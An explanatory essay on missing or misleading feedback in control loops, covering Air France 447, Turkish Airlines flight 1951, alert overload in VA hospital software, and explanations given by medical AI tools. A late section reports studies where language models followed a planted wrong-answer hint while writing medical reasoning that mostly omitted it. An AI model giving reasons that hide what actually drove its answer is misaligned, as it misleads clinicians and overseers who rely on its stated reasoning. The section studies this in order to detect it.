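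A pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol on the flight director's guidance bars flies the path the computer has calculated. Before the fault, the bars guided the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude. The computer needs valid data from at least two of its three air data sources, so the bars disappeared when the speeds disagreed and came back by themselves when two agreed again, which happened six times in BEA's reconstruction. From 02:10:26 they guided the aircraft to hold a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the pilot had already made it climb. During the long stall warning, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the change. During the warning, the nose stayed close to the bar, on average slightly above it.

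BEA suggests that he may have fallen back on a memorised procedure for stall warnings after take-off, which calls for full thrust and a pitch of 12.5 degrees. He did set full thrust, and asked his colleague, "I'm in TOGA, right?", meaning the full-thrust position. Following the bars could have led him to much the same pitch, so the procedure and the display would have seemed to confirm each other. Near 38,000 feet, the engines had too little thrust for the procedure to work. This matches one of Harrington's templates, in which a person learns a script in training and applies it where it does not fit.

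Training had shaped other beliefs too. The co-pilots had practised stall warnings in a simulator, at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Their theory courses had presented flying too fast and flying too slowly as equally dangerous. *Lessons from the Air France 447 Disaster* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) interprets the accident as the failure of a system that normally runs very safely and predictably but can spiral out of control when something unusual happens. Because unusual events are rare in such a system, its operators have little chance to find out that a belief is wrong.

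The stall warning later became the most misleading signal. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to be accurate, so to prevent false alarms, the designers had the computers treat the angle as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. With the nose high and the aircraft falling steeply, the measured speeds dropped below that limit, and the warning stopped while the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speeds recovered and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

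The pattern was less regular than this episode suggests. The warning restarted ten times after 02:11:45, and BEA links two of those restarts to a nose-up input. BEA does not claim that the pilot drew the wrong lesson from the pattern, but it does conclude that the repeated starts and stops made the situation harder to analyse for the captain, who had arrived in the middle of events and never mentioned a stall.

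The pilot monitoring was also a controller and could have corrected the pilot flying. He noticed the climb from the instruments and asked his colleague several times to descend, but didn't give a target pitch or altitude. On this aircraft, one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving his sidestick. The pilot monitoring also switched the right-hand display to another source of speed data, apparently to help, which prolonged the false reading in front of the pilot flying. When the long stall warning began, the pilot monitoring was trying to call the captain back.

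### Can anyone know what the pilots believed?

The recorders preserved words, stick movements and some of the displayed data, but not what the pilots believed. Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning, and BEA says it could not determine what the pilot flying was trying to achieve in pitch. He may have disbelieved the warning or never registered it. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning, and people under a heavy workload can miss even loud sounds. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reported that the investigators explained most of his nose-up inputs but not all of them.

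An analyst who is free to assign beliefs can make any action look reasonable, and nobody can ask the pilots what they believed. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure?*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton used BEA's account to map what the crew and the cockpit systems knew at each stage, and what they should have known but did not. When a third analyst repeated the work independently, agreement was 91 per cent on the items of knowledge in the map and 75 per cent on the missing ones, which gives some idea of how much judgement is involved. Both figures measure only how consistently people read BEA's report, which already contains BEA's own inferences about the pilots.

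Salmon and his colleagues argue that the crew, cockpit and aircraft together lost awareness of the situation, and that investigators should ask which exchanges of information failed rather than who lost track. This approach avoids guessing what people were thinking and turns attention to the design. But a designer still has to know how a person is likely to read a signal, since the bars were dangerous only because a pilot might follow them.

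A better safeguard is to ask whether a proposed belief accounts for anything besides the action it was meant to explain. The belief that the aircraft was too fast passes this test fairly well. Almost a minute into the long stall warning, the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and then tried to extend the speedbrakes. Nothing he said or did gives similar support to the belief that the aircraft could not stall, which rests on what pilots commonly think. His earlier use of full thrust fits a response to the stall warning better than a fear of overspeed, so he may have changed his mind or never settled on one explanation.

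BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and none of the crews appears to have applied the procedure for it. In a wider set of 17 accounts, many crews reported noticing the stall warning and thinking it inconsistent with the situation. Distrust of the warning was therefore foreseeable and had little to do with the accident pilots in particular. Their long climb was unusual, since the 13 aircraft generally stayed within about a thousand feet of their altitude, apart from deliberate descents. In a separate case in 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, but they pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded.

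BEA attributes the violence of the first inputs on flight 447 partly to startle and emotional shock. This complicates Harrington's claim that a person's goal can stand in for internal state, because a startled pilot may have the same goal as a calm one but handle the controls quite differently. Her templates include stress and fatigue as reasons why a person cannot identify the right action. That does not quite describe a pilot who pulls too hard before he has had time to think.

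Analysts can help prevent the next accident without resolving much of this uncertainty. A loss scenario written before an accident has to be plausible, but it need not be true of any particular pilot. An analyst with the A330's design documents could have found that the stall warning stops below 60 knots and that the guidance bars can return with a different target. The analyst could then have asked how a pilot might interpret the silence or the bars. If pulling back on the stick is a plausible response, the design needs attention. Flying's *The final chapter* reports that BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

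The procedure for unreliable airspeed already includes switching off the flight director, which removes the bars. But the bars reappeared on the displays in the earlier incidents, which suggests to BEA that those crews had not switched it off.

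## Incomplete feedback: missing, late, ambiguous or unused information

The stall warning on Air France 447 stopped for a reason the pilots could not see. This is one way feedback can be incomplete, and the table lists seven. Most of the examples come from the alert software in American veterans' hospitals and the 2009 crash of a Turkish airliner.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Never designed in | An infusion pump does not calculate how soon the bag will run dry |
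| Lost | A hospital records why it introduced an alert, but nothing links the record to the alert once it is in use |
| Delayed | A hospital is several versions behind on a supplier's alert because news of the updates comes late |
| Compatible with several states | No drug alert appears, either because the drugs are safe together or because the alert is broken |
| A stand-in for the quantity that matters | A count of dismissed alerts serves as a measure of useless ones |
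| Present but unnoticed | The frame around a falling airspeed flashes amber while both pilots work through a checklist |
| Available but read by nobody | An altimeter's computer stores details of its faults, and mechanics do not download them |

In Thomas's scheme, the first five forms belong to class 2 (inadequate input), while an unnoticed signal is usually class 1 (correct input, unsafe command). Unread information is class 1 if it is on the decision-maker's screen and class 2 if it is in a database that nobody has the job of opening. In the second case, a better screen would not help because the decision-maker never receives the information.

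### Alerts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 inpatient facilities and more than 1,300 outpatient ones, according to *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, by Leveson, Thomas and colleagues. Some use an Oracle electronic health record that includes a clinical decision support system (CDSS), which checks each patient's data against a set of rules. A rule might trigger a warning when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, or a suggestion to order a blood test when a patient has taken a certain drug for months without one.

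Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied STPA to this system. They interviewed experts who work with it and sorted the scenarios into Thomas's four classes. They do not claim that the list is complete. The control loops look like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Orders drugs and tests, overrides alerts | The patient's symptoms, the record, alerts |
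| CDSS | Shows an alert, blocks an order | Data in the patient's record |
| Health IT team | Adds, changes and removes rules | Tickets from clinicians, technical logs, statistics on ignored alerts |
| Clinical council (specialists in one field) | Approves requests for new or changed rules | Clinicians' requests, the IT team's view of what is feasible |

Clinicians use an alert to learn about the patient, but the IT team needs to know whether the alert appears when it should.

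The VA has about 4,000 rules, and three or four people manage them. About a third are "model rules", which Oracle supplies to all its customers. The IT team cannot edit these, so it writes extra rules to fill the gaps. Oracle's next update may break the extra rules, and Oracle does not reliably announce its updates.

The first scenario explains why the IT team does not fix a broken rule. The team learns of broken rules mainly through tickets, which are fault reports that clinicians can choose to file. Some clinicians will complain when a rule annoys them by firing at the wrong moment, but they have nothing to complain about when a rule stops firing. Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, describes how a rule can stop firing when the record's internal code for a drug changes but the rule still looks for the old code. The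 team may then take the lack of tickets as a sign that the rule is working. Kim puts this scenario in class 1 because the drug database did show the new code.

The problem extends beyond the VA. In a 2016 survey that Thomas and colleagues cite, 93 per cent of chief medical information officers reported at least one CDSS malfunction at their organisation in the past year. The officers learned of malfunctions from user reports (83 per cent), their own use of the system (48), testing (31) and reviews of performance reports (21). In *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, a follow-up presentation from March 2026, Thomas, Kim and colleagues compare the percentages for user reports and officers' own use. They conclude that thousands of staff report only about twice as many malfunctions as one officer finds alone. But the four percentages add up to 183, so they probably count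 the officers who named each route, not the malfunctions, and cannot support that comparison. They do suggest that routine monitoring finds little.

If a clinician does file a ticket, the IT team can pull an audit report that retraces every step of a rule's logic. The report works well for checking a new rule, but its underlying log goes back only 30 days. In the second scenario, a rule has gone wrong and the team pulls the report too late. If the fault is still there, the team can watch the rule misfire today but cannot see when it last worked or what changed at that point. If the fault comes and goes, the evidence may be gone. The only lasting record is a list of the alerts that appeared, which does not show alerts that should have appeared but did not. Reliance on tickets makes the short log more harmful, because the longer a ticket takes to arrive, the less of the relevant log is left.

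In the third scenario, a clinician enters data in a form that the rules cannot use. A patient tells her doctor that she takes a herbal remedy, and the doctor types this into the notes instead of the medication list. The rules use only formal entries, not free text, but nothing on the screen indicates this. Months later, a colleague orders a drug that reacts badly with the remedy. No alert appears, and the patient does not mention the remedy again because she assumes it is in her record.

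The colleague would see the same empty screen in several other situations. An outside provider may have coded the patient's existing drug differently. The two drugs may be in the same order, and the software may compare each only with the patient's existing drugs. The software may have skipped the check because the server was overloaded. Or the drugs may be safe together. Knowing more about drug interactions in general would not help the colleague tell these cases apart. Listing the compared drugs on the screen would help with most of them, and a notice that the check had not run would show when an overloaded server had caused the software to skip it.

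Some doctors know from their training that they should make a formal entry but skip it because they are short of time. The unsafe control action is the same, but this scenario is class 1. A quicker form might change what these doctors do, but a warning about free text would give them no new information.

In the fourth scenario, a clinician gives a treatment known to interact badly with the patient's condition, even though an alert appeared. The alert looked just like others of little clinical importance, which the clinician had got into the habit of closing to finish the day's work. Thomas and colleagues put this in class 1 because the warning was present and correct. It could also be class 2 under Thomas's own slides, because there were more alerts than the clinician could keep up with. In either case, the designers could make serious alerts look different, but this would work only as long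 as few alerts were marked that way.

### How too many alerts act as missing feedback

In one 30-day period, the system produced 10 million alerts, or almost four a second. Thomas and colleagues report that clinicians overrode 85.1 per cent of them across all agencies and rules, and another count gave 92 per cent.

Suppose that one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the software flags every dangerous order but also one in ten of the safe ones. In 1,000 orders the clinician sees about 101 alerts, only one of them for a dangerous order. Reading each alert for ten seconds takes 17 minutes, while clicking them all away takes less than two. Once clicking has become a habit, the dangerous order goes through as it would have without the software. The warning appeared on the screen but did not influence the decision, so for the purposes of control it was missing. The patient may even be worse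 off than with no alerts if a pharmacist or manager assumes that the software has dealt with drug interactions.

The 2026 presentation uses the term "nuisance alert" for one that is false or calls for no action. People's performance can measurably suffer when more than about 10 per cent of alerts are nuisances. Above a second threshold, somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent, having alerts is often worse than having none. Both thresholds are rough and depend on the setting.

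The presentation then puts the VA's nuisance rate at 85 to 92 per cent by mistakenly counting every overridden alert as a nuisance. A clinician who dismisses a correct and important warning, as in the fourth scenario, also adds to the override rate. Some messages are purely informative, and clicking "OK", their only button, counts as an override too. A handful of rules account for a very large part of the total, and several of those concern business processes, not necessarily care. The real nuisance rate may therefore be well below 85 per cent, though it would have to be less than half that figure to fall under the higher threshold. Nobody at the VA knows the real rate because nobody is responsible for calculating it.

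The overrides should themselves be useful feedback. If clinicians dismiss an alert 99 times out of 100, someone should ask whether it is worth showing. At the VA, no group monitors false alerts or has the task of reducing them, and the IT team has neither the time nor the mandate to do so. Useless rules therefore stay in place, and clinicians learn to ignore the useful ones too. Alerts that make clinicians sign off an impossible task before they can reach the next screen have the same effect.

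The 2025 report makes five recommendations:

1. Give the rules a formal owner, who watches for changes in clinical guidelines, checks whether each rule helps patients, and keeps the reason for the rule attached to it.
2. Look for faults before they reach patients, through hazard analysis, studies of how people use the software, and automatic monitoring of changes such as new drug codes.
3. Set up a simple and dependable way for the vendor to announce new versions of its rules.
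4. Provide enough staff to monitor the existing rules as well as answer tickets.
5. Have accident investigators ask whether a rule contributed. Members of the IT team told the researchers that they had never received any findings from such investigations.

The follow-up recommends that designers replace the lone "OK" button with a choice such as "Accept" or "Ignore", so that a click shows how the clinician responded to the alert. Whoever creates a rule should state how it is expected to change patients' outcomes, so that software can later check for that change. When a clinician ignores an alert, the system should prompt for a reason.

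That last proposal could easily add to the problem. At the present volume, even five-second explanations would take clinicians about 11,800 hours a month. Asking about a small sample of alerts would provide much of the same information. Neither document reports a trial of any of these changes at the VA, so the case for them rests on the scenarios and on practice in other industries. Leveson and colleagues warn that a feedback channel has to be designed so that people will use it. The VA records the reason for every rule with unusual care, but the staff who later repair a rule cannot easily find that record.

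### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The main source is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The first officer was flying the aircraft from the right-hand seat with the right autopilot on. The captain was instructing him, and a third pilot was observing. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. The right one worked, but the left one read -8 feet while the aircraft was at 2,000 feet.

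The right autopilot took its height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, took its height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left marked its own reading unusable. The left altimeter's computer labelled the reading "normal", which meant only that it had detected no fault. With the flaps extended and the left altimeter reading below 27 feet, the autothrottle entered the mode for the last moments of a landing and cut the thrust to idle. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its descent path, and the speed fell. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes the two systems as diverging.

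| Local time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:23:43 | 2,000 | 185–195 | A false landing-gear warning sounds; the captain's display shows a radio height of -8 feet |
| 10:24:09–10:24:23 | 2,000 | 175, falling to 168 | The crew start the descent. The autothrottle's mode label changes to "RETARD" and thrust goes to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the descent path |
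| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew extend the flaps to the landing position |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed starts to drop below the value the crew have selected |
| 10:25:38 | About 500 | 126 | The frame around the speed reading turns amber and flashes |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | About 107 | The control columns shake to warn of an approaching stall |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 | – | The pilots select full thrust, but the aircraft has already stalled |

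The crew knew that an altimeter was faulty. The captain had said "radio altimeter" after an earlier landing-gear warning, and the observing pilot mentioned the fault again during the descent. But nothing in the cockpit or the pilots' manuals showed which altimeter the autothrottle was using. From the manuals, a pilot would have concluded that it used the right-hand altimeter when the right-hand autopilot was engaged. In 2004 Boeing had warned crews not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for a landing when a radio altimeter was out of order, but it put the warning in a guide for dispatching aircraft with known defects. Crews consult that guide before departure, and this crew had no known defect to look up.

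The only direct sign of the wrong mode was the word "RETARD" at the top of each pilot's main display. Everything else looked right at first. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it met the descent path from above and had to lose both height and speed, so the pilots would have expected idle thrust. The Dutch Safety Board calculates that for about 75 of the 100 seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft was doing what the crew had asked of it. After that, the sign of trouble was thrust staying at idle when it should have risen, and people find it hard to notice that something has not changed.

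The last 25 seconds are harder to explain. The speed reading was correct, the nose was rising well above its usual angle, and the amber frame flashed for nine seconds. The pilots were busy with the landing checklist, which they had started late, and had spent nine seconds trying to arm the speed brakes. The observing pilot was passing a message to the cabin crew. The captain called out "500 feet", which he could have read on the right of his display. The left of the display, at the same eye level, showed about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed. The Board says it is not clear why nobody noticed.

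Missing and ambiguous feedback therefore explains the first part of the descent well but the end only partly. The airline's rules also required the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet, because the checklist was unfinished and the aircraft was not yet set up for landing. Climbing away at that point would probably have saved the aircraft, whatever the altimeter showed.

When the stall warning came, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward at once. The captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew did not select full thrust until nine seconds after the warning.

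The airline and the manufacturer had lacked feedback for much longer than the crew. Recorders on this aircraft had captured 148 wrong radio heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, but pilots had reported only a few. Some of the false readings were too high to appear on the display. On two earlier flights, the autothrottle had entered the same landing mode too soon, but neither crew wrote it down, because the fault did not come back or mechanics could not reproduce it on the ground. Turkish Airlines had the recorded data but did not use it as a main source for maintenance. Its flight safety department received 550 reports from cockpit crews in 2008, none about the altimeters.

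Boeing therefore saw little of the problem. It received about 13,000 reports a year on this family of aircraft, but in 2008 only 15 described an altimeter fault that had affected the automatic flight system. Boeing estimated that altimeters had given wrong heights without a failure warning 456 times that year. It had reviewed two cases of premature idle thrust in 2004 and decided that they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. The VA's IT team also depends on voluntary tickets, so in both organisations the people who judged how serious a fault was saw only what busy operators had chosen to write down.

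The Board thinks more reports could have prompted Boeing to look again. It also thinks Boeing already knew enough in 2004 to warn pilots.

### The cost of more information

Supplying missing information may not help if operators don't look at it or don't know when to use it. On the 737, a label could have shown which altimeter the autothrottle was using. But it would have joined a row of mode labels that already included "RETARD", and research that the Board cites found that pilots do not actively look at these labels. Boeing argued that no alert would tell the crew when to use a checklist for a faulty radio altimeter, and that the right response could depend on which altimeter had failed and on the version of the aircraft.

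Even an accurate display takes attention to read. Older cockpits showed speed on a round dial, and a pilot could see from the angle of the needle that the speed was wrong. The 737-800 shows speed as figures on a moving tape, which pilots have to read and think about. Psychological research suggests that this takes longer than checking a needle and is harder when something else needs attention.

More up-to-date information can also help one controller and hinder another. One VA rule automatically replaces a patient's dosing weight, the figure used to calculate drug doses, with the latest measurement. This helps on wards where doctors forget to enter the weight. But cancer specialists want it to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy, and after an update they have to review the treatment plan by hand.

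Both cases suggest having software compare readings where no judgement is needed. The two altimeters on flight 1951 differed by some 2,000 feet, and software could have detected that without the pilots' attention. From 2006, new 737s with a different make of autothrottle had such a check, which allowed the landing mode only if the two heights agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one on flight 1951, could not use the software. Tests after the accident showed that even the newer version did not always prevent the unwanted mode. It was still an improvement on letting an automatic system act on one faulty sensor, a weakness that reappeared on the Boeing 737 MAX.

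A similar check at the VA would count how often each alert rule fires and flag a sudden drop. It would probably catch a rule that had stopped working after a drug code changed, without relying on clinicians to notice a missing alert. The flag would have to go to a rule owner with time to act on it, or it would go unread.

Some decisions need a person, and for those the form of the signal matters a great deal. The Board asked Boeing and the aviation authorities to assess an audible low-speed warning, and to make it compulsory if it proved effective. A pilot who is reading a checklist can still hear a warning. Requiring proof that it worked was sensible, because the audible stall warning on Air France 447 had not been enough.

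Operators are also more likely to heed a new signal if designers remove some old ones. At the VA, the quickest gain may come from correcting or retiring the few rules that produce so many of the overrides. That would free some of clinicians' attention without adding anything to the screen, and the system already has the data needed to identify those rules.

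## How an explanation can mislead an operator

Some software shows the operator a reason along with its output. A chest X-ray tool might display "pneumonia" and add that there is a dense patch at the base of the right lung, or colour that part of the image. This explanation is another input to the doctor in the control loop. It may lead the doctor to believe both that the patient has a dense patch there and that the tool has read the image properly and deserves trust.

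Designers often add explanations for the sake of the second belief. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests without giving a reason. The software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. Hildt thinks the lack of reasons may have contributed, but nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts, a fairly high number of which were false.

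A reason should raise a doctor's trust only if it tends to look different when the tool is wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 70 per cent of cases. Its explanations look convincing in 90 per cent of the cases it gets right and in 30 per cent of those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the tool is right, given a convincing explanation, is

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

If the explanations look convincing 90 per cent of the time whether the tool is right or wrong, the same calculation gives 0.7, the probability the doctor started with. Even if every word of such an explanation is true, it has misled a doctor who feels surer after reading it.

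### Five ways to mislead

Researchers call an explanation unfaithful when it doesn't match what produced the output. For example, a tool might output "pneumonia" because the image came from a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals use for patients too ill to walk, but cite a dense patch in its explanation. An operator can't detect this by checking the patch, because it may really be there. If the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone, the tool will make more mistakes, but its explanations will be as plausible as before.

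An explanation that accurately shows what a model relied on may not show whether the output is right. Colour over the lower right lung may correctly mark where the tool found its evidence, but pneumonia and a collapsed section of lung can both appear there, so the colour can't distinguish between them. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* about two common explanation methods, which show the features that most influenced a prediction but not what the model has learned to associate with them.

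Software can also use true statements to support a wrong conclusion. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built a chest X-ray tool that chooses a finding and then writes a sentence to support it, using wording learned from radiologists' reports. The tool does this even when the finding is wrong.

Vague explanations are hard to fault. For example, the explanation "Increased shadowing, which may reflect infection, fluid or collapse" would fit many abnormal chest X-rays, so it looks equally plausible whether the tool is right or wrong.

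The timing of an explanation also affects whether it misleads. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, right lower lung" before opening the image will probably look there first. Kayser and colleagues cite concerns that people focus on the parts of an explanation that confirm what they already expected. If the doctor had written down an impression first, the same sentence would serve as a second opinion.

### What the operator can detect

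Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was clinically correct. They counted the higher-rated half of the explanations as correct, so a "right" explanation in the table may still contain errors. The names and diagnoses in the cells come from their study.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation right** | *Convincing.* The tool correctly reports pneumonia. The doctor can confirm the reasons on the image | *Misleading.* The tool wrongly reports bleeding into the air sacs. The doctor can confirm the reasons here too, so checking them does not expose the mistake |
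| **Explanation wrong** | *Confusing.* The tool correctly reports aspiration (inhaled food or fluid). The doctor can spot errors in the reasons and may reject good advice | *Revealing.* The tool wrongly reports a collapsed section of lung. The doctor can spot errors in the reasons and is right to doubt the advice |

A doctor can check whether an explanation is right by comparing its reasons with the image. The decision depends on whether the advice is right, so the check helps only to the extent that the explanation's accuracy matches the advice's. It often did in this material, where explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information. Making the explanations more accurate without improving the advice weakens that link, because more of the wrong advice then comes with a correct explanation (the "misleading" cell) instead of an incorrect one (the "revealing" cell).

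The table does not include faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes what actually produced the output. An explanation may describe the lung correctly even if the system based its output on something else, and the doctor cannot detect this by looking at the lung.

### A loss scenario for a chest X-ray tool

The unsafe control action in this invented case is "The doctor (source) does not provide (type) antibiotics (control action) when the patient has bacterial pneumonia (context)." In the broad class 1 scenario, this happens even though the X-ray and the temperature chart correctly indicate pneumonia.

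The analyst asks what the doctor believed and how that belief arose. The tool displays "pulmonary oedema", which is fluid in the lungs, often from a failing heart, and adds "enlarged heart, hazy shadows at both lung bases". The patient has had heart failure for years, so both statements are true, but they were also true last month. The doctor reads them before opening the image, finds both signs and takes the match as confirmation. The doctor then attributes a new, denser patch on the right to fluid as well, puts the mild fever down to a recent vaccination, and prescribes a drug to remove the fluid.

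A more faithful explanation would not help here, because the tool may really have relied on the enlarged heart. Displaying last month's X-ray alongside the current one would help more, because the doctor would be less likely to mistake old signs for new ones. So would having the tool list findings that do not fit its conclusion. The hospital could also hide the output until the doctor has recorded an impression, but that would take time in every case, and it would do little for this patient if the known heart failure had already led the doctor to think of fluid.

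### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. Kayser and colleagues made theirs with a widely used method called Grad-CAM. Their network reduces the X-ray to a grid of 7 by 7 positions and records how strongly each of 1,024 learned patterns is present at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "pneumonia" would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger, and uses the results as weights. It adds up the weighted patterns at each position, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the 49 values over the image.

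On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each position covers about 5 cm, so the smooth colouring looks more precise than it is. Setting negative totals to zero also hides the areas that counted against pneumonia, which a doctor would want to see when deciding whether to believe the tool.

Another method, LIME, explains a network's output without looking inside the network. It hides different parts of the image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The explanation describes this simple model, which, as Hildt points out, only approximates the original. Hildt discusses a study in which three networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with more than 82 per cent accuracy. LIME highlighted some of the same brain areas for all three, but also different ones for each. The networks may have relied on different areas, or LIME may have approximated some of them badly.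 Either way, a doctor who sees only one of these maps should not assume that it shows which areas the disease affects.

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the finding goes away. For *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of doctors' reasoning about chest X-rays, researchers blacked out the region that defines a finding and counted how often a model still reported it. They also asked models to interpret an X-ray without supplying one. If a model describes an X-ray it never received, the description can't be based on the image. The result with a blacked-out region is harder to interpret because the rest of the image may still suggest the finding. For example, an enlarged heart could suggest fluid in the lungs.

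### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write out step-by-step reasoning that reads like an account of how it reached its answer. Researchers can test whether the account is accurate by adding a cue that could change the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the same 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then asked the questions again with an added line that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

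| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option after the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Two of the three models usually gave medical reasons for answers that came from the hint, without mentioning the hint. The researchers searched for mentions automatically and may have missed subtle ones. Mentioning the hint did not stop Claude from following it, but it would at least have given a reader grounds to discount the answer. However, the models' choices changed little when the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B.

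The hint was a crude, plain statement of the right answer, which software built to follow instructions might reasonably accept. Clinicians often give subtler hints. A doctor who types "likely pneumonia?" into a request may receive a list of reasons for pneumonia that looks like independent support but partly reflects the doctor's own guess. Afolabi and colleagues did not test such hints.

Sometimes the system records the influence but does not show it to the reader. Many recent models produce long reasoning before the answer, and users may see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases, not specifically medical, in which a misleading hint had influenced an openly available model. In 55.4 per cent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8 per cent, neither mentioned it, so about two-thirds of the answers left out the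 hint. An engineer could pass the mention on to the user in the first group of cases, but not in the second, where the reasoning does not contain one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many explanations that omit a hint are incomplete rather than false. When the researchers sampled 16 explanations for each question and considered them together, the share of cases with one type of hint that passed their test rose to nearly 90 per cent for one small model, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. This result helps in judging what models are able to report, but it matters less to a doctor, who reads only one explanation.

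Even a careful reader can't count on finding the flaw. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint might work. It might produce an obviously illogical step, which a reader could catch, or it might add a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, none of which has to be wrong.

### Why removal tests are harder to interpret

Researchers also test a model's stated reasons by deleting the parts of the question it cites. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the words in the question that each step of its reasoning was based on, then blanked out those words one step at a time. Only about 10 per cent of the deletions changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six mostly small or older models on 150 questions. Deleting a medical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3 per cent of the time.

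These figures are weaker evidence than the hint test, although they seem to show that most stated reasons do not affect the model's answer. A model may use both fever and a dense patch to diagnose pneumonia and still give the same answer when either is missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time understates the steps' influence.

They also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, meaning that deletions corrected a larger share of the 8 to 14 questions a model had got wrong than they spoiled of the 86 to 92 it had got right. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected.

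Chance affects the other figure, because the models did not always answer consistently. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, average consistency ranged from 73 to 96 per cent, so some answers that changed after a deletion may have changed by chance. That could also help explain why cited concepts mattered more often when the answer was wrong (39.8 per cent) than when it was right (21.2 per cent), since a model that is unsure of its answer will change it more easily, whatever is deleted. In their worked example, one of the concepts counted as a real cause is DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, but their summary of the case never names the syndrome, so it is unclear what they deleted.

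*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a changed answer does not prove that the original explanation was faithful either. It also notes that grading explanations against a checklist covers only what they state, not why the model produced them. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool's reasons are faithful therefore has to experiment on the tool. The hint test is the easier experiment to interpret because the experimenter knows what changed the answer.

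### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Pilots, too, have followed guidance without knowing the reason for it, as when the guidance bars on Air France 447 reappeared with a new target. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now working out what explanations it should require from artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that users and authorities need enough information to understand a system's purpose, the assumptions behind it, the meaning of its results and its limits. How much explanation they need depends on the safety risk and the setting in which they use the system. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and suggests that authorities ask whether the role planned for the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal situations.

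EASA separates explanations for operators from those for engineers. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It places "operational explainability" under human factors, and the explanations used in development and after operations under AI assurance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the 2026 draft of the next version, summarises operational explainability as the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators get more detailed technical explanations.

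This division makes sense because engineers can test for faithfulness before a flight and pilots cannot test for it during one. It also means that, unless the engineers have checked, an explanation could suit the pilot in timing and detail and still be unfaithful. EASA recognised early on that engineers might not always be able to check. A 2021 draft of its first concept paper said that it might not be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough, and that the remaining risk would then need other treatment.

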